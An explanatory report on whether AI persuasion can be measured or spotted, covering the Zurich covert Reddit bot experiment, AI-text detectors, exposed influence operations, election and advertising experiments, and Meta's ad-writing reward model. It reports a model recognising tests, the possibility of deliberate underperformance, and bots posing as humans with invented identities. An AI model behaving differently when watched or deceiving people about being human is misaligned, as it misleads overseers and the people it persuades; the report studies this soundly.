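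Trials with people are affordable for a large company. If each of the 10,101 participants in Google's study had taken half an hour at £12 an hour, paying them would have cost about £60,000. Time is a bigger constraint than money, since OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, whereas the expert contest took seven months.

Most trials also consist of one short typed conversation, although the more worrying kinds of influence build up slowly. Gausen describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people sought out an AI companion more over time while enjoying it less, a pattern that a single session can't reveal. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google plans to study voice, video and AI agents, and is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

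Newer models are also harder to test because they increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a summary of Google's 2026 safety report on that model, Mowshowitz says that this awareness was much higher than before and that its effect on the results was unclear. In one case, Argon reasoned that it must not cheat because it would end up in a research paper as a famous example of a deceptive AI. Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading oversight, but manipulation wasn't on that list.

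Whether a model suspects it is being tested should matter least when researchers openly tell it to be as persuasive as it can, since the model would have to underperform on purpose to spoil the result. It matters more when they are measuring propensity, or what the model tends to do. If a model avoids guilt trips because it suspects a test, it may still use them on a real customer, and the test score would not show this.

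Developers also have unreleased models. Google's framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and it requires safeguards against misuse only for external use. Staff could work with a more persuasive model for months before its release. They would be the first people it could persuade, and the public would have no test results for it.

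## Whether targets and platforms can spot AI persuasion

Once a model is in use, the people it talks to and the platforms that carry its messages may notice what its developer missed. They might notice that the speaker is an AI, that it is trying to persuade someone, or that it has succeeded. They can notice one of these without the others. Anyone who opens a company's chatbot knows it is an AI but may not realise that it is steering them. A text message from a political campaign is obviously meant to persuade, but the recipient may not know whether a volunteer or a program wrote it.

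| What there is to notice | Evidence a target has | Evidence a platform has |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | The wording, often of a single message | Everything the account has posted, when, and from where |
| It is trying to persuade | The setting, and whatever the speaker admits | Similar messages from many accounts |
| It has succeeded | A memory of what they used to think | Clicks and replies, but rarely opinions |

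In a covert experiment, AI accounts argued on a Reddit forum for four months and nobody exposed them, even though everyone there knew that commenters were trying to persuade. Members also announced publicly when a commenter had changed their views.

### The Zurich experiment

ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used for its persuasion tests, has about 3.8 million members. Someone who posts an opinion there awards a "delta" to any comment that changes it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich put AI into the live forum without telling its members or moderators. Their short write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure:

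1. Software picked new posts that the AI could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each one to one of three versions of the AI.
2. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The "community aligned" version was a GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.
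3. The AI wrote 16 replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay, typically around 15 minutes.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that the bot claimed an identity or life story of its own in 43% of them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A prompt given to the model falsely stated that the users had consented, according to 404 Media's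 *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Deltas went to 18% of the personalised version's comments, 17% of the generic version's and 9% of those from the community-aligned version, which imitated successful comments. Human comments won deltas 2.7% of the time. The small benefit from personal details and the poor result from imitation both fit the *Levers* experiments.

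The gap between the AI's 18% and the human 2.7% probably overstates how much better the AI argued. The human figure covers everyone who replied, including people who wrote a quick line, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The bots could also invent personal experiences to suit the argument, which honest members couldn't do. And a delta may mean only that someone conceded a point, so it is hard to compare with a shift on a 0 to 100 scale.

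The researchers also discarded every post that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 of 1,061. If the three versions had equal shares, those 478 posts earned about 70 deltas. Even if the discarded posts earned none, the success rate would be 70 ÷ 1,061, or 6.6%, still more than double the human rate, so the AI was very likely more successful than the average commenter. It is unknown whether it would have beaten a skilled person who was also free to invent a past, and the researchers scrapped the study before publishing a full paper.

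### How it came to light

The forum's moderators and members learned about the bots because the researchers disclosed them. The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, as a planned step of the study, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Reddit said it did not know about the experiment until it was over. The company banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

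The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. When the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed that the risk was low and called the study one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had ever seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.

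The researchers' defence is only partly convincing. Warning each member would have ruined the experiment, but the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission in confidence. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators would have refused, but that hardly justifies not asking them and was instead a reason to find another method.

The write-up states that no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. This doesn't show that nobody suspected it, because someone who did may have scrolled past without saying so. Individual members also had little evidence to judge by, since the 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 threads and few people saw two of them side by side. The comments look less natural when read together. Half were between 200 and 256 words long, and Jaidka and Ahmed found that they were more adversarial than human comments on the forum and appealed to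 authority more. Reddit held all of this text, but it would first have had to work out which 33 accounts to compare.

An account whose profile said it was an AI had more trouble in *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), which tested a system that fact-checks YouTube videos and debates in the comments. YouTube removed many of the account's first comments, probably treating them as spam because they contained links or said they came from a bot. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and left. This was a small trial on another platform, but it suggests that ordinary moderation can penalise a bot for disclosing that it is a bot.

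### Recognising an AI

People often fail to recognize an AI even when they are looking for one, and they fail much more often when it has been told to act human. In a Turing test that Jones and Bergen ran in 2025, participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a human character to play, and 36% of the time when it didn't.

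People struggle to spot AI writing partly because they rely on the wrong clues. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked people whether a human or an AI had written short self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, and found that they did little better than chance. Readers took first-person wording and mentions of family as signs of a human author. A model can produce both on request, and 65% of the Zurich bots' comments appealed to personal experience. Factual mistakes don't help people spot AI either, since targets in the expert contest could hardly tell false claims from true ones.

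An AI posing as a human in a live chat has to limit its speed and length, because a partner who produces 300 words in a second is obviously not typing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI held to human speed and length lost its lead over coached debaters. An AI posing as a human on a forum gives up almost none of its advantage, because nobody expects an answer within a second and long comments are normal.

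### Labels and warnings

If people can't recognise AI text, labels could identify it for them. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, the EU AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have imposed similar requirements.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly told participants that an expert AI model had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. PsyPost's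 *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* notes that the data are from 2024 and the messages were deliberately factual, which may have made people less likely to distrust them. The word "expert" in the label probably also reduced distrust.

Labels can also backfire. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false posts about science seem more credible and correct ones less credible.

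Believing that they are talking to a machine can make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Pilot studies suggest that people see little point in arguing with an AI. Participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded.

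In the Yale tuition study, Claude was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human. People may defend their politics harder than their views on when to exercise, which few care deeply about, but none of these experiments supports the hope that people will resist persuasion once they know they are talking to a machine.

Warning people that the AI is biased against their party works better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, for instance about rent control. Before the conversation, some read that its training data favoured the opposing party, next to a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. The warning cut persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%), and the share of people who reversed their view entirely fell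 from 34% to 22%. Warned participants also wrote more and argued more, the opposite of what Tomaino found.

So people seem to argue less when they know the speaker is a machine, but more when they suspect it serves someone else's interests. A label that stated who was paying for a chatbot and what they wanted might protect people better than "AI-generated" does. It would also disclose the influence, which matters if influence is manipulative because it is hidden. But suspicion can also make people resist accurate information. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful in this experiment, so the warning left more people holding a mistaken belief.

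The warned participants also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, and it did persuade them less. People's sense of whether a chatbot has persuaded them may therefore be roughly right on average. This is useful to researchers comparing groups, but an individual target can learn very little from it.

### How companies find covert campaigns

Platforms can look for accounts that belong together without judging any single post. Accounts that were created on the same day, connect from the same devices or share the same links at the same hours probably have one operator. Identical wording used to be a useful sign too, but a model can write the same message in many different ways. Location can also reveal a fake account. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* describes one "American freelance writer" whose Instagram account was based in Iran, according to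 Instagram's transparency information.

An AI company has different evidence because it can read the requests behind the posts. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators reached the models through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian.

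The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work, especially reports to their superiors. These reports described a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, that recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also wrote that they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Polish news report on one event led a Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught.

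The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles published in about a dozen outlets. The campaign also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

OpenAI had trouble telling what the operators of the Russian campaign had achieved, even with their own reports. The operators had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, and OpenAI couldn't confirm all of their claims, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI rated the campaign five on an impact scale, the second-highest level and the highest it had ever given, because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it in public. Such responses show that a story spread, but not how many people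 it convinced.

### Campaigns that nobody catches

Reports like OpenAI's include only the campaigns that somebody found, and those may be unusually careless. Suppose 20 out of 100 campaigns are careless, and investigators catch 60% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. The reports would then describe 12 careless campaigns and 4 careful ones. A reader would conclude that 75% of campaigns are careless, when the true share is 20%.

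The campaigns that get caught could also be more successful than average, because a campaign that reaches millions of people gives journalists and rival governments more chances to notice it. The reports may therefore miss many failures as well as some successes. Whichever way the bias runs, the caught campaigns don't show that AI influence operations usually achieve little.

The delay before some campaigns are disclosed also suggests that AI persuasion can go unnoticed. The earliest article that OpenAI linked to the Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025, 15 months before the announcement. The Zurich accounts used GPT-4o and Claude, but the forum learned about them from the researchers, not from either model's developer. Such use may be hard for developers to spot because a request for a persuasive reply to a stranger's opinion looks harmless by itself, and thousands of students make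 similar requests.

Each AI company also sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts that supported the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had not produced the institute's website content, and that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the site were copies.

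An operator who runs an open model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. The Zurich team could have run one of its three models, Llama 3.1 405B, this way because it is open. Such operators still have to post somewhere, so platforms can examine their accounts. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI in two-way text conversations. Campaigners in India and Brazil rely heavily on WhatsApp, where encryption prevents the company from reading messages, so the target may be the only person able to notice the AI persuasion.

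### Automatic detectors

Software that recognises AI-written text would help platforms most, since they could run it on everything. One widely used method, Fast-DetectGPT, has a language model read a text $x$ and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the words in the text, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same log-probability for alternative words that the model might have chosen in those places. People pick surprising words more often than models do, so human writing tends to score lower.

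AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew its detector, which caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), at the University of Chicago, found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on longer passages. Forum comments are harder to classify because they are short and because detectors have to keep up with new models. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 223,775 comments, found that Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect comments from only one model, GPT-4o, which was by then more than two years old.

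Even a good detector raises many false alarms when covert AI is rare. If a share $p$ of comments comes from AI, and the detector catches a share $s$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human comments, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

Take 100,000 comments, of which AI wrote 1,000. A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will flag 900 AI comments and 990 human ones, so slightly more than half of its accusations are false. The table compares OpenAI's old detector with this one and a still better one, both invented for illustration:

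| AI text caught | Human text flagged | Correct flags if AI writes 1 comment in 100 | Correct flags if AI writes 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 9% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

A platform can do much better by judging whole accounts rather than single comments. The Zurich accounts in the released archive posted about 46 comments each. Out of 46 comments, the middle detector would flag about 41 from a bot and usually none or one from a person. The real advantage is smaller because the detector's mistakes are not spread evenly across accounts. It might repeatedly flag someone who has an unusually regular style or who uses a chatbot to correct their English. The chatbot user is posting AI text, but isn't deceiving anyone about their views. The detector would also miss most of the Social Research Center's output, because real employees wrote it.

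Detectors of manipulative language have the same base-rate problem, and their signals are weaker. In Google's study of Gemini, the automatic check flagged 30.3% of replies when the prompt called for manipulation and 8.8% when it didn't. If one chatbot in 100 had such a prompt and all chatbots wrote equally often, only 3.4% of the flagged replies would come from chatbots told to manipulate.

Many tactics also appear in good arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to outside sources, such as laws or research reports, in 75% of the Zurich comments, and a careful human expert would cite such sources too. Software can detect an appeal to fear in a message about flood insurance, but judging whether the appeal is manipulative also requires knowing how likely the house is to flood.

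## Whether polls, votes and sales would show it

Even if targets and platforms miss an AI persuader, its effects might show up in election results, opinion polls or sales. Many people judged AI's influence on the US midterms of November 2026 by the results. Campaigns and their allies had spent at least $187 million on adverts made with AI, more than 90% of it for Republicans, many of whom lost. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gives its conclusion in its title, and the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* also concludes that AI disinformation hadn't become a direct problem.

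The results can't support that conclusion, because a Republican who lost by four points might have lost by five without the adverts, or by three. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* raises the possibility that the adverts worked, but too weakly to matter against a Democratic landslide. KPBS relies on the opinions of strategists and voters, but Chen and colleagues cite research in which people's judgements of a message's persuasiveness rarely matched its measured effect. The adverts were also mostly videos, so they are weak evidence of what a chatbot can do in conversation.

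### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers could randomly divide voters into two groups, let an AI campaign contact only one of them, and find out how everyone voted. The number of people they would need in each group is

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference they want to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test a power of 80%, meaning that if the difference is real, the test will find it four times out of five.

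When a candidate has about half the vote, $\sigma$ is 50 percentage points, because each voter counts as either 0 or 100. Detecting a one-point difference in vote share therefore takes about 39,200 people in each group.

But a campaign doesn't reach everyone. If it reaches 5% of voters and moves them by 3 points, the average for the whole group moves by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 points, and the test needs about 1.7 million people in each group. If researchers could identify the people the campaign reached, and the people in the control group it would have reached, they could compare just those people and test for the full 3 points. They would then need only about 4,400 people in each group, 400 times fewer.

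Before the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026, a group supporting Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If the assistant raised support for Taylor by 3 points among those who replied and had no effect on anyone else, it won her about 300 votes, or 0.027 points among everyone it texted. Researchers comparing everyone it texted with a control group would need more than 50 million people in each group to detect an effect that small, and Wisconsin has only about six million people.

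The organisers could have run a much better test by having half the texts come from an assistant that discussed something neutral, then comparing only the people who replied. About 5,000 replies on each side would have been just enough for this comparison. But they would have given up half their audience, and they would have had to ask people how they voted, which many would not have answered.

### Too small for a poll, large enough to win

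A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than ten times the 0.15-point shift. Averaging many polls reduces this error, but not the errors that polls share. If one party's supporters are less willing to talk to pollsters, every poll will have too few of them.

An election result has no sampling error, since officials count every vote, but nobody knows what the count would have been without AI persuasion. In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about five million, or 0.24 points. If 0.15% of those voters, about 7,500 people, had switched from Biden to Trump, Biden's margin would have fallen by 15,000 votes and Trump would have won the state. Polls couldn't have distinguished that outcome from an ordinary close election.

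Political campaigns can find out more by withholding their messages from some voters at random. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, did this in 2020 with an eight-month, $8.9 million programme of online adverts against Trump in five swing states. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout among 1.7 million voters in the programme, who received an average of 754 adverts each, with turnout among 287,735 voters whom Acronym had left out. The estimated effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Even with two million people, the experiment couldn't rule out an increase of 0.15 points.

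It also couldn't measure whom people voted for, because the ballot is secret. Researchers can ask people how they plan to vote, but voting intentions aren't the same as votes, as David Rand, one of the researchers behind the chatbot election experiments, says in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). A campaign could instead randomise whole neighbourhoods and compare their official counts, but neighbourhoods also shift for local reasons, which makes a small effect harder to find.

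### Advertisers and their own sales

Sellers have much better data than campaigns, since they record what people buy and can often match purchases to the adverts people saw. But Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, found that most large advertisers can't tell whether their adverts pay. They analysed 25 randomised experiments in which big American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on adverts.

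Their typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit, it needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even and 35 cents to earn a 25% return. Average sales during the campaign were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. Putting these figures into the formula for voters gives:

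| What the retailer wants to know | Difference in sales per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Did the advert return 25%, or have no effect? | $0.35 | 720,000 |
| Did it return 25%, or only break even? | $0.07 | 18 million |
| Did it return 10%, or only break even? | $0.028 | 113 million |

Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The typical confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide, so an estimated return of 20% was consistent with anything from a 30% loss to a 70% profit. In the journal version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao estimate that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

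They also imagine a company that could show a Super Bowl advert to 50 million viewers and hide it from 50 million others. On their assumptions, the company would need annual revenue of at least $2.1 billion to afford the advert. But if its revenue were too high, ordinary variation in its sales would hide the difference between a 5% return and breaking even. If the company keeps half of each sale as profit, that upper limit is about $1.7 billion, so no company could meet both conditions. If it keeps a quarter, the limit is about $3.4 billion, and only companies with revenue between those two figures, $2.1 billion and $3.4 billion, could meet both.

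Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. An AI that persuaded 10,000 people to buy something almost nobody had bought before would be easy to notice, while one that won the same number of customers for a supermarket chain would not.

### Comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't

Without a control group, comparing people who saw an advert with people who didn't can mislead, because platforms show adverts to people who are likely to respond. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advert that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 per sale, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, the difference due to targeting is 600 times that break-even effect.

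Analysts try to correct for this by comparing people who are similar in other ways. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 Facebook advertising experiments, with a median of about 7 million users each, to test how well that works. Facebook had randomly chosen a control group for each experiment. When the campaign's advert won the automatic auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook showed the runner-up instead, so control users saw what they would have seen without the campaign.

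The researchers first measured each advert's effect using the control group. They then estimated it again without the control group, by comparing users who had seen the advert with users who hadn't and adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an advert increased an action.

| Action | Randomised experiment | Better adjustment method | Other adjustment method |
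|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases and other final steps, the better method gave nearly five times the true figure. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2019) had reported similar failures in 15 earlier Facebook experiments. Gordon and colleagues blame missing data more than the methods. Facebook would need detailed records of every auction to correct the bias, but it doesn't keep them because they would take up so much space.

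Anyone who tries to measure AI persuasion by comparing chatbot users with other people has the same problem and far less data. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate may already be losing faith in their own party. If they later switch, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or they may have been about to switch anyway.

### Campaigns that cancel out

Suppose two parties each use AI to reach 5% of voters and move those voters 3 points toward itself. The result is the same as if neither had used AI, but if one party stopped, the other would gain 0.15 points. Both parties therefore have good reason to keep paying for AI, even though the vote totals may not change.

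Opposing sides in real campaigns often spend similar amounts. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts advertising in US Senate races at $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats in the two weeks to 11 October. If every dollar had won the same number of votes, the net effect would have been the same as if Republicans alone had spent about $70 million, or 15% of the total.

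Effects can also cancel out within one campaign. Acronym's adverts hardly changed overall turnout, but Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that the adverts raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference was barely statistically significant. If it is real, the adverts helped Biden while hardly changing the number of people who voted.

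Comparing places where campaigns spent more with places where they spent less doesn't solve the problem. Campaigns buy more adverts in close races, and a candidate who is falling behind may spend heavily to catch up and still lose, which could make effective adverts appear to cause defeats.

### Signs that would be easier to see

The most reliable way to detect an effect is to compare people who were targeted with a control group, and some campaigners already do this on a large scale. Progressive Turnout Project and The Movement Cooperative's *Optimizing Two Waves of People-Powered Postcards* (2023) describes an experiment on 5.3 million voters in 2022. If its organisers had split those voters evenly into two groups, they could have detected a change in turnout of about 0.12 percentage points. An AI campaign could run the same kind of experiment, but it would not have to publish the result.

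Sudden changes in donations are another possible sign. If a charity that usually receives about 1,000 online gifts a day, give or take 100, started using an AI fundraiser and gifts jumped to 1,300 a day, its staff would notice within a week. If the same rise took a year, the daily total would grow by only 25 each month, which the staff could easily attribute to a stronger economy or a better website.

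Even a sudden rise may come from more attempts at persuasion rather than better ones. Suppose fraudsters make a million calls and deceive one person in a thousand. An AI that doubles the number of calls produces 1,000 more victims, and so does an AI that doubles the success rate. Police reports would look the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires counting the calls that failed. Fundraising has the same problem, since AI makes appeals faster to write. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) reports that one progressive group says AI cut the time it spent drafting appeals by a third.

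A shift in spending from human persuaders to AI might also be visible. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that Convos, the firm behind the Wisconsin assistant, worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. But firms that sell this service say their clients prefer not to disclose that they use it. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that counts of AI adverts are also incomplete, because the researchers find them through news reports, disclaimers and odd-looking images.

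Spending is weak evidence of persuasiveness. A campaign may switch to AI because it costs less than staff, even if it persuades no better. Lewis and Rao found that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, which makes sense if few of them know what works. It would be stronger evidence if a fundraising firm that records every gift replaced its canvassers with AI and paid the same per conversation, since the switch would save no money.

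### Who holds the data

| Data | Who holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who voted | Election officials and, in the US, campaigns and researchers who obtain the records | Whom they voted for |
| Opinions and voting intentions | Pollsters | Whether an AI tried to persuade the person |
| Conversations | AI companies, texting firms and their clients | Usually, what the person did next |
| Adverts shown and withheld | Advertising platforms, which give advertisers summaries | Votes, and purchases that sellers don't report |
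| Sales and donations | Sellers, charities and payment companies | What persuaded the person |
| Fraud losses | Banks and police | Failed attempts and unreported losses |

Measuring persuasion requires a random control group and at least two of these records matched for the same people. In Wisconsin, the campaigners could match their own list of conversations to the public record of who voted, but outsiders have only the public record. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies misinformation at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that it was too early to say whether the safeguards for the midterms had worked, and called researchers' reliance on social media companies for data "problematic".

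## What advertising platforms have that other persuaders lack

Companies that record who saw which advert can use those records to improve persuasion as well as measure it. Persuading people on a large scale takes a capable model, access to people's attention, and outcome data, meaning records of what people did after seeing a message. Anyone can rent a capable model or download an open one, but a few advertising platforms control much of the attention and the outcome data.

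The number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose 10,000 people agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot, and it wins over 5% of them. The campaign gains 500 supporters. A platform that shows an advert to 100 million people wins over 50,000, even if the advert persuades only 0.05% of them.

Outcome data is less essential at the start. The AI that beat the champion debaters needed only a written prompt, although earlier experiments had used outcome data to find which prompt worked best. Anyone who wants to improve on that AI needs new outcome data.

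### Who sells the attention

Emarketer's *Meta to Surpass Google in Digital Ad Revenues for First Time Ever* (2026) forecasts that three companies will take 62.3% of the world's spending on digital advertising in 2026:

| Company | Advertising revenue, 2026 | Share of digital advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $243 billion | 26.8% |
| Google | $240 billion | 26.4% |
| Amazon | $82 billion | 9.0% |

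Their share is nearly as high when the total includes television, print and posters. The research company WARC expects them to take 59.7% of all advertising spending outside China, according to Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). Another research firm, Madison and Wall, estimates that the three took 56% of American advertising revenue in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

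Axios' *Ad market reaches its highest share of GDP* (2026) reports that Chinese platforms now outnumber American ones among the world's ten largest sellers of advertising. One of the Chinese platforms is ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

A platform's share of advertising spending can differ from its share of people's attention. Advertisers pay Amazon well because its visitors are about to buy something, even though people spend far more time elsewhere. People also spend many hours with friends, television and, increasingly, chatbots. Still, the spending figures show where an outsider will probably have to go to buy an audience.

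### How a platform learns which words work

A company with an audience can improve its messages by repeating a simple loop:

1. A model writes several versions of a message.
2. Software shows each version to a random group of people.
3. The company records how many people in each group click, buy or sign up.
4. It trains the model to write more like the versions that did best, and starts again.

The second step needs a very large audience, because the differences between versions are usually small. Suppose 3.1% of people click on one version of an advert and 3.3% on another. The formula for voters in an election shows that a test needs about 120,000 views of each version to detect this difference reliably. An outsider who paid five cents a view, the price of the YouTube adverts in the Yale group's estimates, would spend $12,000 to compare the two versions. A platform shows that many adverts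 all the time and advertisers pay for them, so it earns money while it collects its training data.

Larger differences take far fewer views to detect. Telling a 3% click rate from a 4% one takes only about 5,300 views of each version, which a shop with a decent mailing list could manage. Smaller persuaders can therefore find the big improvements, but only the platforms can distinguish hundreds of small ones from chance.

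### Meta's advert-writing model

Meta's paper *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in detail. The model, AdLlama, suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Advertisers can run up to five versions of an advert at once.

AdLlama began as the smallest version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta had released in 2023. Meta first trained it to imitate good adverts, some written by a larger model and some by paid writers. AdLlama was later tested against the model this produced. The next stage of training used data that only Meta had.

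For years, advertisers had been entering several versions of their text for the same advert, with the same picture and the same intended audience. Jiang and colleagues collected about seven million pairs of these versions and marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as the better one. They used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text $y$ a score $r(y)$. The difference between two scores predicts which text will do better:

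$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If the first text scores one point higher, for example, the reward model gives it a 73% chance of getting the higher click rate.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes texts, receives scores for them and changes so as to score higher. It was trying to maximise

$$r(y) - \beta \times \text{drift} - \alpha \times \text{length}.$$

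The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from how it wrote before, the third stops it from padding its adverts, and no term rewards accuracy.

On new pairs of texts, the reward model picked the better one only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Problems with the data probably caused much of the error. Some texts had only 2,000 views, and with so few, two versions with true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would be ranked correctly only about 64% of the time. The platform's software also decided who saw which version, so some texts may have done better because they were shown to people who were already more likely to click.

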